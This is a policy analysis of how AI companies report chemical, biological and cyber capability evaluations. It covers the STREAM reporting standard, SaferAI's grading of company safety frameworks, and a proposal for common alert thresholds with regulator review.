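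Under the criterion on thresholds, a company should state which scores would show that a model has or lacks the dangerous capability. For full marks, it must also explain why it chose those scores and disclose whether it chose them before the test. In the standard's invented example, a company has registered in advance that a score below 60 percent is strong evidence against expert-level troubleshooting. A higher score is only weak evidence of danger and leads to more tests.

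Other criteria cover the number of questions, the elicitation, the uncertainty in the scores and the human baseline. The company should also report how much time its staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements about the results. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the company can show it to an independent body, which vouches for it in the report.

Three of STREAM's developers then applied it to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025. For most tests, two of them worked independently before all three settled their differences, and they invited the companies to object. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* reports that, of the 23 criteria in the overall comparison, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were only partly met by any report, and seven were not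 met by any.

None of the three reports gave concrete conditions that would have proved its overall conclusion wrong. Anthropic had published criteria for many of its individual tests of Opus 4, but it hadn't said in advance what it would conclude if the results were mixed, as they were.

Missing details can change what a score seems to show. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 percent on an early version of VCT in which the model picks one answer, which suggested that o3 was no better at virology. When SecureBio used the test's harder select-all format, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Compared with human experts, the model scored higher on three of six tests and was plausibly level on the other three, though the experts had taken a harder version of one.

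These reports came out before STREAM, so they serve as a baseline and can't show whether companies ignored it. A STREAM score also measures only the quality of the reporting. A company could get full marks for honestly describing a bad test or for explaining a threshold that is far too high. The first version doesn't cover red-teaming or trials with people, which companies have relied on more as models have come to score near the maximum on the question sets.

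### Grading the frameworks

SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, graded the promises in 12 companies' frameworks rather than the companies' test reports. It scored each framework from 0 to 100 percent on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more checked the results.

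Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI at 33. Google DeepMind scored 20 percent, the median was 18, and Cohere scored lowest at 8. The scores are low partly because the standard was deliberately demanding, but a company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

Eight of the 12 companies scored 10 percent or less on numerical thresholds for risk. Most used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful." OpenAI got credit for a number, but it concerned how much AI speeds up AI research. No company specified what probability of disaster it would accept.

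SaferAI also found no measurable standard for safeguards in xAI's framework, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. This seems to conflict with xAI's 2025 rule that its system must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. SaferAI may have used an earlier edition of the framework or counted the rule under another heading.

The ranking depends heavily on what the graders count. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind in SaferAI's ranking, but another project, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. SaferAI also discloses a conflict of interest, having helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The finding about numbers is more reliable than the ranking, because anyone can check whether a framework contains numbers.

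Some of the scores are out of date. SaferAI graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and version 3 relies even less on fixed criteria. The grades also cover only what companies wrote. A careful company with a short document could score below a careless one with a long document, and a company could get credit for a threshold that no dangerous model would reach. Auditors could tell these cases apart by comparing the document with what the company does. Illinois' SB 315 deals with audits.

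### The search for one minimum threshold

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues proposed replacing the companies' separate thresholds with a common minimum. Every company would measure it the same way, and any company could set a stricter threshold. Anterola and colleagues worry that if one company adopts weaker or less verifiable triggers, its competitors will feel pressure to do the same.

Their clearest example comes from hacking. GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack on a company's network in two of ten attempts, and OpenAI treated the model as High. Claude Mythos Preview completed the same simulation in six of ten attempts, but Anthropic's policy had no threshold for hacking, so the result triggered no requirements. Anterola and colleagues propose that any successful attempt within a fixed computing budget should trigger stronger safeguards, a condition both models would have met.

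For biology, they looked for a test that could do the same job. It had to be unsaturated, validated across the field and cover the whole path to an attack. These are their main candidates:

| Test | Saturated? | Validated? | Part of the path covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | No | Yes | Practical laboratory knowledge |
| OpenAI's long-form questions | Yes | Yes | Mainly early planning |
| ProtocolQA, short answers | Nearly | Yes | Early and middle stages |
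| TroubleshootingBench | No | Partly, by OpenAI | Practical laboratory knowledge |
| Anthropic's trials with experts | Not applicable | Partly, by Anthropic | Close to the whole path |

No candidate meets all three criteria. Anthropic's trials come closest to covering the whole path, but nobody outside the company can repeat them. VCT is widely used and models can still score higher on it, but it covers only one kind of help.

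Anterola and colleagues therefore describe what a common threshold would need but don't set one. They would use the simulation described earlier, which combines experts' estimates for each stage of an attack. A model would meet the threshold only if it raised the overall chance of success enough and its help was concentrated at the stages where physical obstacles or a lack of practical skill now stop most attackers.

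They add this condition because models already help a great deal with information, which they argue leaves the overall chance of success unchanged. Their own formula doesn't support that. In the earlier three-stage example, perfect information at the first stage doubled the overall chance, from 0.10 to 0.20 percent. The common threshold would not count this increase because it came from the first stage. The condition makes sense only if attackers could already find nearly all the information they needed without AI.

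Delivery of the weapon, one of the most important stages, also has no test, and nobody has collected the expert estimates for the other stages. A group led by the research organisation FAR.AI is working on this for the EU. Until the group has results, the proposal is mainly useful as a list of what to measure.

The three leading companies already describe their lower thresholds in much the same way, but similar wording doesn't fill this gap without a shared way to test whether a model has reached them.

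### Should thresholds be common and public?

The case for common thresholds is strongest where one company's safeguards depend on another's. SaferAI points out that both OpenAI's framework and the Anthropic policy it graded allowed weaker safeguards if a competitor had released an equally dangerous model without them. If every company has such a clause, one careless release can lower the standard for all of them. A common minimum would limit how far the standard could fall, provided somebody enforced it.

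But a bad common threshold could do harm. If regulators had set the threshold as a VCT score in 2025, every leading model would probably exceed it by now, and companies might have trained their models on similar questions. A minimum can also become the usual standard, because a company that meets it can tell critics it has followed the rules.

The law itself shouldn't set exact scores, because they can go out of date between reviews. Some of Anthropic's test criteria from May 2025 were out of date within a year, while the EU chapter's lead drafters suggested reviewing it about every two years. The law could still require each company to choose scores before testing and explain any later change. OpenAI already promises to publish material changes to its governance framework, with reasons, within 30 days.

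When test details must stay secret, both STREAM and the EU Code let an independent body see what the public can't. This review depends on staff who can understand the material, and the Code's drafters wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. Outside review works less well for nuclear weapons, because the Code lets a company withhold whatever national security laws require it to keep secret.

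On present evidence, it makes more sense to standardise how companies report and test against their alert thresholds than to set the same threshold for all of them. Each company would give its thresholds to a regulator before testing, publish them with the results, and run at least one test in the same way as its competitors. The EU Code already provides much of the process for this. A company has to approve its framework at least two weeks before a model goes on sale and give it to the AI Office within five business days of approval, so the Office should have it about a week before release. If the Code required the framework to include the alert thresholds, the Office could check whether a company had changed a threshold after seeing the score.
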